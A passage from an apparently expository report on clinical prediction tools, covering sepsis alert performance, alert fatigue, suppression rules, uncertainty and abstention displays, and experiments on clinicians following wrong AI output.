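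Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the second version silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, in 198,494 visits and stays. Their results are close to those for the ward tool's two thresholds. At 60% sensitivity, the positive predictive value was 20%. At 82% sensitivity, it was 11%, and the model flagged 21% of all patients. By these figures, the lower threshold adds about 19 flags for each extra case of sepsis it catches. The model offered a net benefit only where a false alert does little harm.

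As with the Deterioration Index, these percentages depend on whether researchers count stays or single scores. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 visits and stays at three hospitals near Boston both ways. They found 6 false alerts for each true one when they took each patient's highest score, and 24 when they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences if the tool alerts each time a score is high.

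| Version and setting | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value, by stay or visit | Positive predictive value, by score | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Michigan (2021 study) | 33% | 12% | – | – |
| First, Michigan, before treatment | 20% | 5% | – | – |
| First, Houston, within 6 hours | 15% | 8% | – | 0 minutes before sepsis |
| Second, four health systems | 60% | 13–26% | 3–5% (12 hours) | 1.4–7.1 hours before clinicians acted |
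| Second, Mass General Brigham | 82% | 11% | – | 3.4 hours before sepsis |
| Second, Tufts | 62% | 14.5% | 4% (8 hours) | 2 hours before sepsis |

The last column mixes lead time before a patient meets the criteria for sepsis with lead time over clinicians. An alert three hours before the patient meets the criteria is of little use if the doctor ordered antibiotics an hour before the alert. Only the four-system study gives the lead over clinicians, and it covers only the patients the model caught. Even among these patients, at least a quarter of alerts at the Oregon site gave no lead. At Mass General Brigham, leaving out scores from after the first order for cultures or antibiotics did not reduce discrimination for the definition of sepsis the model was trained on. Leaving out scores from after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, reduced it from 0.89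 to 0.75. The second version of the model seems to give some real warning, but a buyer should ask for its lead over the hospital's own doctors, measured from their first sign of suspicion.

### Why staff dismiss alerts

The best evidence on why clinicians dismiss alerts comes from reminders and drug warnings in general practice, not from predictive tools. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* examined about 1.6 million such alerts, sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in New York between 2010 and 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

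The same data gave little support to the idea that desensitisation causes alert fatigue. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had responses that peaked early and then declined. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came later in the season had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere.

Repeated reminders seem the obvious ones to cut because they achieved very little. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, and for drug warnings the figure was 99.9%. Low acceptance may be partly a cause of repeats rather than a result of them, because a reminder that a clinician ignores is likely to fire again. If the ward tool rescored patients every 15 minutes and sent an alert each time, a patient who stayed above the threshold for six hours would generate 24 alerts.

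Newer studies of monitoring on wards and in intensive care mostly find the same discontent with alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. Some nurses had switched the alarms off. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where sepsis alerts fired more than twice as often as desirable, and often after staff had already recognised the illness. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the alerts.

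Clinicians do engage with some predictive alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS, a sepsis tool developed at Johns Hopkins, generated 31,591 alerts at five hospitals, and that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. At one hospital, the developers had followed staff advice and made the tool wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which gives up some warning time for greater certainty. The tool's high precision, its evaluation page and the close involvement of clinicians may all have contributed to the high response, and their effects can't be separated using these figures.

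### Count dismissals of true alerts

A high dismissal rate alone can't explain why staff ignore alerts, because it doesn't show which alerts they ignored. Hospitals and researchers still often treat it as evidence of bad practice. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) repeats a figure that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes it to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model.

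Suppose that two hospitals use the ward tool at the lower threshold. In each, staff dismiss 130 of the 163 alerts, or 80%.

| | True alerts dismissed | False alerts dismissed | All alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1 of 16 | 129 of 147 | 130 of 163 |
| Hospital B | 13 of 16 | 117 of 147 | 130 of 163 |

Staff at Hospital A are excellent at identifying the patients who need help, while staff at Hospital B dismiss true and false alerts at almost the same rate, as would happen if they closed every alert without reading it. A manager who saw only the 80% figure would miss this difference and give both hospitals the same training.

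The figure to watch is therefore the share of true alerts that staff dismiss, although a dismissal does no harm if the patient is already getting the right care. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* reports 2,643 alerts on a maternity unit. Nurses answered 52% by recording that the doctor already knew and treatment was under way, and left fewer than 1% unacknowledged. It seems fairer to criticise the tool for telling nurses what they already knew than to praise the unit for its compliance.

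A dismissal may also begin a sensible response. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease, which users overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. That was a treatment recommendation and not a prediction, but a ward doctor who closes an alert and walks to the bedside would leave a similar record. (Recorded reasons for overriding come up again later, in the design of disagreement.)

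Successful responses also distort the count, because an alert looks false when staff prevent the event it predicted. Suppose staff respond to 10 of the 16 true alerts and prevent three of the events. The records will then show that staff dismissed six of 13 true alerts, or 46%, when they actually dismissed six of 16, or 38%. The auditor should also check what counts as "true". *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* tested a model on past records and found that only 11% of patients with an alert met its criteria for sepsis. However, 29% had an event such as a culture, treatment for infection, a transfer to intensive care or death within 48 hours of the alert. Some patients without an alert also have cultures taken, so the tool shouldn't be credited with all of that 29%, but labeling the alerts for everyone outside the 11% "false" is too strict.

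It is still unsafe to close alerts unread. When an alert has a 1 in 10 chance of being true, a doctor who dismisses it without looking will usually be right but is still taking a bad risk. An auditor can review the records of patients who deteriorated after a dismissed alert and check whether anyone had examined them or already begun treatment. Cases where no one had done either need an explanation.

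### Interruptive alerts, passive displays and tiers

A pop-up that staff must acknowledge before they can continue is hard to miss, and it is the most common form of alert in real-world use, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. But it interrupts whatever the user was doing. In interviews by Newton and colleagues, one junior doctor described opening a chart with a specific goal and getting an alert about something else, which was "not a priority" at that moment. Bad timing can make even a correct alert useless. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a prompt to verify home medications that fired if doctors opened the task before pharmacists had finished their part.

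A passive display, such as a dashboard, works only if staff remember to look at it. A ranked list of patients above a threshold is more useful when someone has the job of working through it, as a pharmacist might each morning. But the list does little for a patient who deteriorates an hour after the pharmacist reads it.

Messages to a phone or pager can reach staff who are away from a computer, but few good studies compare delivery routes. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* randomly assigned sepsis alerts to different routes. Clinicians took a median of 169 minutes to acknowledge alerts in the electronic record and 102 minutes to acknowledge those sent by pager. The trial ended early, after 48 alerts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

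A hospital can use both of the ward tool's thresholds by tiering its alerts. The 61 patients above the higher threshold trigger an interruptive alert, and 20% of them will have the event. The 102 patients between the two thresholds appear in amber on a list that the nurse in charge reviews at set times. About 4% of them will have the event, twice the ward average. The other 837 patients get no alert, and 4 of them, or about 0.5%, will have the event. The list gives staff a chance to find four more patients who will have the event without interrupting them another 102 times.

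Staff may come to read amber as "fine for now". If they see red alerts all night, they may stop opening the list, and the four extra patients are then no better off than if the tool had never flagged them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, reports that tiered alerts have proved feasible in single-site studies, but this does not show that they help patients. Two tiers are probably enough for a ward, because each extra tier needs its own response and gives staff another colour to interpret.

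### Suppression rules

Suppression means that the tool withholds an alert it would otherwise send. Each suppression rule prevents some nuisance alerts, but it can also withhold an alert for a patient who needs attention.

| Rule | What it removes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No repeat for a fixed time after any alert | Repeats while the score stays high | An early false alert hides a later true one |
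| No repeat after a recorded review | Alerts about a patient someone has just seen | The patient worsens after the review, or the review was careless |
| No alert once treatment has begun | News that staff already have | The treatment is failing, or is for something else |
| Alert only if a second reading or sign agrees | One-off errors, such as a pulse taken after physiotherapy | The alert comes late when a patient worsens quickly |
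| No alerts of a kind this clinician usually dismisses | Alerts that the clinician finds irrelevant | The tool stops sending the true alerts the clinician was neglecting |

Silencing the tool for a fixed period after each alert is the easiest rule to program, but it also has the clearest evidence against it. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the positive predictive value remained low. When Tuttle and colleagues applied the same rule to hourly scores, discrimination fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

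The timing of alerts explains why. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in a patient's first two hours were high enough to alert, compared with 1.7–2.9% later. 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours, so a false alert soon after arrival could silence the tool for much of the period when sepsis was most likely. The fall to 0.53 may exaggerate the harm, since the first alert might have led someone to watch the patient closely. That is a good reason to start the silence when someone records a review, because if it starts when the alert appears, an alert that nobody read can silence the next one.

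If an alert rule depends on whether someone has reviewed the patient, staff need a quick way to record the review. In the children's intensive care unit, the alert kept firing unless the nurse completed a screening form exactly as the software required, so some alerts repeated because of the form rather than a missed review. A single "patient seen" button would be better, although a tired doctor could press it without seeing the patient.

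For the ward tool, the rules might read:

When the risk is above the higher threshold, the tool should send an interruptive alert. If nobody records a review, it should follow the escalation rule and not repeat the same message. When the risk is between the two thresholds, it should show the patient in amber on the ward list, and send an alert at once if the risk crosses the higher threshold. After a recorded review, it should not repeat the alert for four hours unless the risk rises by half (for example, from 22% to 33%) or a nurse records a new concern. It should always keep the current risk on the screen and log every alert that a rule has suppressed.

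The four hours match the ward's usual gap between observations, and the rise by half is a starting guess. The hospital can test both by running the tool silently and counting the patients who deteriorated while a rule was withholding an alert.

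## Show uncertainty, missing data and limits for the patient at hand

The ward tool's alert rules treat every score as equally reliable. But two patients can both score 20% even though one score is based on fresh observations and data from thousands of similar patients, and the other on a breathing rate measured hours ago and data from only a handful. The doctor needs to know which kind of score she is looking at, and sometimes the tool should not give one.

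### Three meanings of "confidence"

A tool's "confidence" can mean the predicted risk, the uncertainty about that risk, or how well the model suits this patient. Three patients who all score 20% can differ in how uncertain that estimate is and in how well the model suits them.

A 70-year-old man with pneumonia resembles 4,000 patients in the developers' data, 800 of whom had the event. The true rate for patients like him is probably between 19% and 21%. He may still avoid the event, as 80 in 100 such patients do, but no amount of extra data would show in advance whether he will.

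A 24-year-old woman with a rare muscle disease resembles only 30 patients, 6 of whom had the event. That is also 20%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 39%.

A 60-year-old man uses a ventilator he brought from home. It holds his breathing rate at 14, which the model treats as normal. Nobody in the developers' data used one, so the model doesn't apply to him. But because his readings look ordinary, an uncertainty calculation may give him the same narrow range as the man with pneumonia.

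*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that most clinical systems combine uncertainty from unavoidable chance ("aleatoric") and uncertainty from gaps in what the model could learn ("epistemic") into a single confidence score. A doctor who sees only that score can't tell whether to accept and manage the risk or to look for more data or advice.

### Intervals from refitted models

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should report the uncertainty of each patient's risk estimate. The most general method it describes is bootstrapping, which estimates how much the risk estimate would change if the developers had sampled different patients.

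The developers draw a random sample of the same size from their own data, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They rebuild the model on that sample, repeating any step that selected its inputs, and recalculate the patient's risk. They do this a thousand or more times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Riley and colleagues calculated uncertainty intervals for individual patients' risks from two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built both models in the same way, one with data from 40,830 patients and the other with data from 500. The model built with 500 patients gave one patient a 24% risk of death, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Without the interval, that estimate would have looked as reliable as any from the model built with 40,830.

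The interval reflects only sampling uncertainty and leaves out the effects of the developers' other choices and any differences between their hospital and the user's. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, all applied to the same 100 patients. Larger samples greatly reduced the sampling uncertainty, but the variation due to modelling choices, measurement and population stayed large. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimates that the choice of model could wrongly class 3.8 million patients in English primary care as needing a statin, and the usual performance measures did not detect the problem. A narrow interval is therefore only weak reassurance that a patient's estimated risk is right, although a wide one is still a good reason for caution.

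A hospital that buys a model usually can't refit it, but it can check how often the event followed each level of predicted risk among its own patients. If 80 of 400 local patients who scored about 20% had the event, the interval for the true rate is 16–24%. This interval describes everyone with that score, so the woman with the muscle disease gets the same one as the man with pneumonia. The check can also expose a poorly calibrated model. Riley and colleagues show a test of a breast cancer model in which patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 25–45%.

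It is less clear whether a busy clinician needs to see the interval. If she has to act now, the best single estimate usually matters most, and the interval mainly helps her judge whether to get more information first. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that some experts oppose showing intervals, and do not themselves recommend giving them to patients by default. Some calculators do show them. CRASH, a tool for head injuries, gives one example patient a 59% risk of death or severe disability, with an interval of 48–69%. *Highlighting uncertainty in clinical risk prediction* presents a calculator for emergency abdominal surgery that shows a whole distribution of risk.

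### Conformal prediction and unfamiliar patients

Discrimination and predictive value describe a model's performance across many patients. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* points out that they don't show how confident to be in the prediction for one patient. Conformal prediction is meant to show this by comparing the new patient with past patients whose outcomes are known.

For the ward tool, the developers could set aside 100 past patients who had the event and 100 who did not, and give each patient a strangeness score that measures how unlike the rest of their group they are. The tool then scores a new patient as a member of each group and counts how many of the group's 100 patients are at least as strange. If 5 or fewer are, the tool rules out that group's outcome.

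| New patient | At least as strange, event group | At least as strange, no-event group | Outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | No event |
| B | 30 | 3 | Event |
| C | 25 | 35 | Either |
| D | 1 | 2 | Neither |

Patient C could belong to either group, and the data don't show which. Patient D resembles nobody in the data, so a prediction for him would be a guess.

If new patients come from the same population as the reference groups, the tool will wrongly rule out the true outcome for about 5% of patients in each group. This holds even if the underlying model is poor, but the tool will then answer "either" for most patients, which can't be wrong because it rules out neither outcome, but is rarely useful. Of the ward's 20 patients who will have the event, the tool would still rule it out for about one.

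The 5% error limit is also an average across patients, so the errors could all fall on those with kidney failure. The guarantee no longer holds if the population changes, as it would when a hospital opens a new cancer ward. Developers also need a separate reference group for each outcome. Otherwise, a tool could meet the 5% limit overall by ruling out the event for every patient on the ward. It would be wrong for only 2% of them but would miss all 20 events.

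Simpler checks can also identify unfamiliar patients. The tool can apply a list of excluded groups, reject impossible readings such as a pulse of 700, or count the similar patients in the developers' data. All these checks examine only the data the tool receives, so the man with the home ventilator passes them unless his record mentions it. A familiar patient can also get a dangerous prediction. The pneumonia model's data included plenty of patients with asthma, but its low scores for them were still unsafe.

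### How COMPOSER withholds a score

A tool abstains when it withholds a prediction because the data or the patient fall outside what it can handle. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-documented example, COMPOSER, which was designed to predict sepsis in emergency departments and intensive care.

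COMPOSER updates its inputs every hour and keeps the old value when there is no new one. It then reduces the influence of old values by multiplying each value's distance from the average by a weight:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−a² × hours / 24)))

Here "hours" is the time since the measurement, and training sets a different *a* for each measure. A new result has a weight of 1. With *a* at its starting value of 1, a result from 24 hours ago has a weight of 0.54, so an abnormal result counts for about half as much. This stops the model from treating old results as current, but it moves an old abnormal result towards normal. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that missing data can produce a low score in a patient without obvious signs of sepsis, which can give staff false confidence.

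To guard against this, COMPOSER next compares the weighted data with two reference groups, one with sepsis and one without, much as in the table above. If 5% or fewer of the members in each group are at least as strange as the new patient, as with patient D, it labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score. Patients like A, B and C go on to a separate model that calculates their risk. The developers chose reference patients partly for having few missing values and small prediction errors, rather than at random, so the 5% sets how strict the test is but doesn't guarantee an error rate.

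In past records from two US health systems, COMPOSER withheld about 20% of hourly scores for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every score withheld in the period when a warning would have counted. At the second health system, COMPOSER gave 78–86% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network with the same inputs. The two models also handled old values differently, so withholding scores may not explain the whole reduction in false alarms.

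At these rates, the ward tool would leave about 198 of its 1,000 patients without a score, more than the 163 it flags at the lower threshold, which would create a lot of work. About 2 of the 198 would have the event. This is half the average rate for the ward, so a missing score would not in itself be a cause for alarm, but a hospital would have to measure the rate for its own tool. An auditor should count unscored patients who have the event as missed. Otherwise, a supplier could improve the tool's apparent sensitivity by making it abstain on difficult patients.

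### What to show when there is no score

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how users should treat a patient with an indeterminate result differently from one with a low score. Without guidance on the screen, users may treat the two alike.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on 259 US clinicians. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases had no AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or the same predictions with the wrong ones replaced by the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions on which the AI was wrong, plus a few on which it was right but the researchers withheld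 its prediction to make the test more realistic.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as those who saw the wrong predictions. Everyone in the group with withheld predictions had first ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference. Clinicians always saw the no-AI cases first, so tiredness may explain part of the change from that baseline. However, the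 test gave abstention an advantage, because the researchers knew the right answers and could withhold every wrong prediction, whereas a real tool will show some.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the condition was absent. "The model defers to you" gives neither a reason nor an action. *CURE-AI*, a proposed framework for designing such displays, would tie each source of uncertainty to a response, such as getting the missing data, checking again later or passing the decision to a person. For the ward tool, the messages might read:

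> **No score: risk unknown.** No breathing rate recorded since 06:00. Repeat the observations now and the tool will calculate a new score.
>
> **No score: this tool does not cover maternity patients.** Use the maternity warning chart.
>
> **No score: risk unknown.** This combination of readings is unusual. Check that the readings are correct and belong to this patient, then examine the patient.

If a patient has a high score of 22% at 10:00, but the tool gives no score at 14:00 because someone forgot to record a pulse, the screen should still show the 22% with its time, and staff should continue responding to it.

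A tool can also send doubtful cases for a second check. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER, whose earlier use in two emergency departments was associated with fewer sepsis deaths. The new version still rejects unfamiliar cases. When a score falls in a range where alerts are rarely right, it uses a language model to check for other explanations, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung.

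### Whether showing uncertainty changes decisions

Experiments on showing uncertainty to clinicians are few and mostly small. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found only two that tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was. In one, clinicians' diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the AI showed high certainty. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

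In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians read breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right 81% of the time. The AI's "confidence" score was the probability it gave to its preferred diagnosis, which is a predicted risk, not a measure of uncertainty about that risk. When the score was below 90%, clinicians trusted the AI slightly less, agreed with it less and took longer. When the score was 90% or above, their accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than with no confidence score.

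That last result is doubtful. The same table reports the drop of 1.5 points as significant but a drop of 8.7 points with low confidence scores as not significant. This is hard to believe when each clinician saw only 30 images with scores, and one of the numbers may be a misprint. All the clinicians also saw the displays in the same order, so the effects of confidence scores can't be separated from those of practice and tiredness.

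In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts classified blood cells with an uncertainty score beside each AI prediction. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Nobody saw the predictions without the score, so it may still have helped somewhat. But some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which made them look reliable.

Intervals can confuse people who use forecasts at work. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, gave nurses and shift planners staffing forecasts with 95% intervals. Participants often misread the intervals and became less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence could be a good thing if the forecast is doubtful, but not if it comes from misreading the chart. Rollwagen and colleagues also cite a more encouraging experiment on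 skin cancer screening, in which users relied on the AI more appropriately when it gave its uncertainty as a frequency. (A trial of a traffic-light display comes up later, with other designs meant to keep users checking.)

People seem to be more careful when a tool shows low confidence, and they may check less when it shows high confidence. The ward tool should therefore warn about specific problems and never display a "high confidence" badge. Staff may then assume that a score without a warning is reliable, which is another reason to always show the time of every observation.

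### Which limits belong on the screen

A limit belongs on the main screen if it concerns this patient and could change what the clinician does next. Other limits can be one click away, because clinicians will soon give a warning beside every score no more attention than a repeated alert.

| Limit | On the main screen | One click away |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or old readings | Those that could change the response | The full list, with times |
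| Excluded group | "No score", with the reason | The complete list of exclusions |
| Weak testing in a subgroup | A short note, if the patient belongs to it | Numbers of patients and events |
| Uncertainty about the risk | A note, if the interval is too wide to guide the response | The interval and how the developers calculated it |
| General limits | Nothing | Dates of the data, hospitals, overall performance |

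*Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* recommends that tools identify poor-quality inputs and missing information that could affect the prediction. The ward tool can test whether a missing reading matters by trying several plausible values. Suppose a patient has no recent breathing rate. If the risk is 2% with a normal rate of 16 and 22% with a rate of 30, the missing reading determines whether the patient gets a red flag, so the tool should withhold the score and request the observation. If the risk only rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, the tool can show 2% and put the missing reading in the details. If the tool had filled the gap with the ward's average rate, it would have shown about 2% in both cases without any warning.

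Weak testing in a subgroup is harder to display, because the clinician can't fix it. Suppose the hospital tested the tool on 10,000 patients, but only 60 were on dialysis and 2 of those had the event. The observed rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 12%, so the hospital can hardly tell whether the tool's predictions for dialysis patients are right. The note might read "Few dialysis patients in testing: rely more on your own assessment." If the hospital has good evidence that the tool underestimates risk in a subgroup, it should go beyond a note and either recalibrate the tool for those patients or stop scoring them.

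Such gaps can vary with race as well as illness. Riley and colleagues describe a model that predicts emergency care after chemotherapy, whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for Asian or White patients. A hospital should check which groups get most of the warnings and missing scores, because those patients benefit least from the tool.

### How to word a low score or the absence of an alert

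At the higher threshold, 8 of the ward tool's 939 unflagged patients have the event. A nurse deciding about one unflagged patient needs to know that this is a risk of just under 1 in 100. But the tool also misses 8 of the 20 events, or 40%, and anyone who might use the list to decide whom to ignore needs to know that.

Karraz and Shahin argue that the problem grows as staff come to trust a tool, because they infer more from the absence of an alert, especially when they are short of time and want a reason to stop looking. Both this claim and the idea that better wording would help are hypotheses, but careful wording takes little effort.

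The tool should avoid "safe", "clear", "no concerns", green labels and ticks, all of which suggest that someone has examined the patient. "Low risk" needs a number beside it, like any other category. The 1 in 100 figure applies only to patients who receive the usual observations, so the screen should also make clear that a low score is no reason to do fewer of them.

A patient may also have no red flag because the tool has abstained, a review has paused the alerts, or the software has stopped working. If each case leaves the same blank space beside the patient's name, staff can easily mistake it for a low score. Each state needs its own text, and if the tool stops, a banner should show when it last scored anyone.

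With the amber list in use, 837 patients have neither a red nor an amber flag, and 4 of them have the event. The text for such a patient might be:

> **1% risk of intensive care or death by 14:00 tomorrow** (ward average 2%). Scored today at 14:00. Continue usual observations, and call a doctor if the patient, the family or you are worried, whatever the score.

A single line at the top of the ward list can carry the other figure, so that it doesn't have to appear beside 837 names:

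> **This list does not show every patient at risk.** Of every 20 patients who go to intensive care or die within 24 hours of scoring, about 4 have no flag.

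## How often clinicians follow wrong output

The ward tool's screen now shows its limits, but staff may still act on a score based on a bad reading, or check a patient less because the tool hasn't flagged him. Experiments on how often clinicians follow wrong output give figures from 7% to 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the experiments counted and what they used for comparison.

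### From aviation to medicine

In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the early evidence on automation bias in medicine. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the review proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician has the right answer, consults the software and changes to a wrong one. These occurred in 6–11% of cases in the studies the review covered. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites a pooled estimate from 2017 that wrong advice makes an incorrect decision 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, a doctor who would be wrong in 20 of 100 cases alone would be wrong in about 25 with wrong advice.

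Researchers can count negative consultations only if they know what the clinician would have decided alone. Several of the best-known recent experiments did not measure this.

### Experiments that compare wrong advice with right advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

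| Radiologists | Correct rating after a correct suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap in the first row may combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of correct ones. The experiment had no unaided readings, so we can't separate the two. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions, correct suggestions added 15 points and wrong ones took away 45.

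*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor read eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Accuracy was lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the other doctors. The label made no significant difference, so the problem may apply to advice from any source.

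Gaube and colleagues call 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors "susceptible" because they gave a wrong diagnosis in both of the cases where the advice was wrong. Radiologists got about half of these cases right. If every radiologist had the same even chance on each case, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right. The actual figures were both 28%, so the results give little sign that some radiologists are consistently easier to mislead.

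Training in AI did not prevent physicians from following wrong output in a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got unaltered suggestions.

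If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the group shown errors must have scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the comparison group. The study had no group of unaided physicians, so the gap has at least two possible explanations. If physicians working alone would also have scored 62% on those cases, the wrong advice did no harm and the group only missed the benefit of good advice. If they would have scored 80%, good advice added 5 points and wrong advice took away 18.

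The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes another trial that makes the second explanation somewhat more likely. Doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, so good advice may add little. However, that trial used different cases and doctors, and the doctors had to query the model themselves. Sánchez also points out that Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group. Their trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not whether the course made them harder to mislead.

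### Experiments with an unaided baseline

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first on their own and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (7%), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold moved to the wrong side along with the AI. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI therefore led to slightly more bad changes than good ones, even though it reduced the experts' average error. An evaluation that reported only the average error would not have shown this.

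The 7% looks low partly because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If, for example, the AI was wrong for 150 of the 560 estimates and the experts alone were right for 100 of those, the 38 changes from right to wrong would be 38% of the opportunities to be misled. But some of those 38 changes might have happened without the AI, because people who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer.

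The experts also anchored on the AI's number, moving their own estimates about halfway towards it on average. An expert who had estimated 20% alone and then saw 40% from the AI would tend to settle near 30%, on the other side of the threshold. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert and makes different mistakes. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although not as far.

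Other experiments compared wrong output with no output at all:

- In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues tested 120 people on a simulated prescribing system. According to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, they were medical students, and the researchers told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should check a drug reference.
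- *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks.
- Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to classify invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A fictitious AI was always wrong about one type of sample.

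The table adds the clinicians from Jabbour and colleagues' study of withheld predictions. It leaves out omission errors.

| Experiment | Error | No output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues, medical students | Did not prescribe a safe drug | 7% | 64% |
| Aneurysm study, inexperienced readers | Did not rate a harmless finding as unremarkable | 37% | 77% |
| Aneurysm study, very experienced readers | Did not rate a harmless finding as unremarkable | 37% | 37% |
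| Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians | Gave an unneeded treatment | 40% | 55% |
| Vicente and Matute, psychology students | Misclassified a sample | 7% | 22% |

The increase ranges from zero to 57 percentage points, so no single figure for automation bias would be useful. Studies also need an unaided group for comparison. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, a researcher who saw only the 55% could have blamed the AI for all of these errors, although clinicians made most of them without the AI.

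### When the tool gives no warning

Lyell and colleagues' experiment also has some of the best evidence on omission errors. When a prescription contained an error, the students missed it 49% of the time if the system had no alerts and 8% of the time if it showed a correct alert. When the system had alerts but failed to show one for that error, they missed it 78% of the time, so they did worse than with no alerts.

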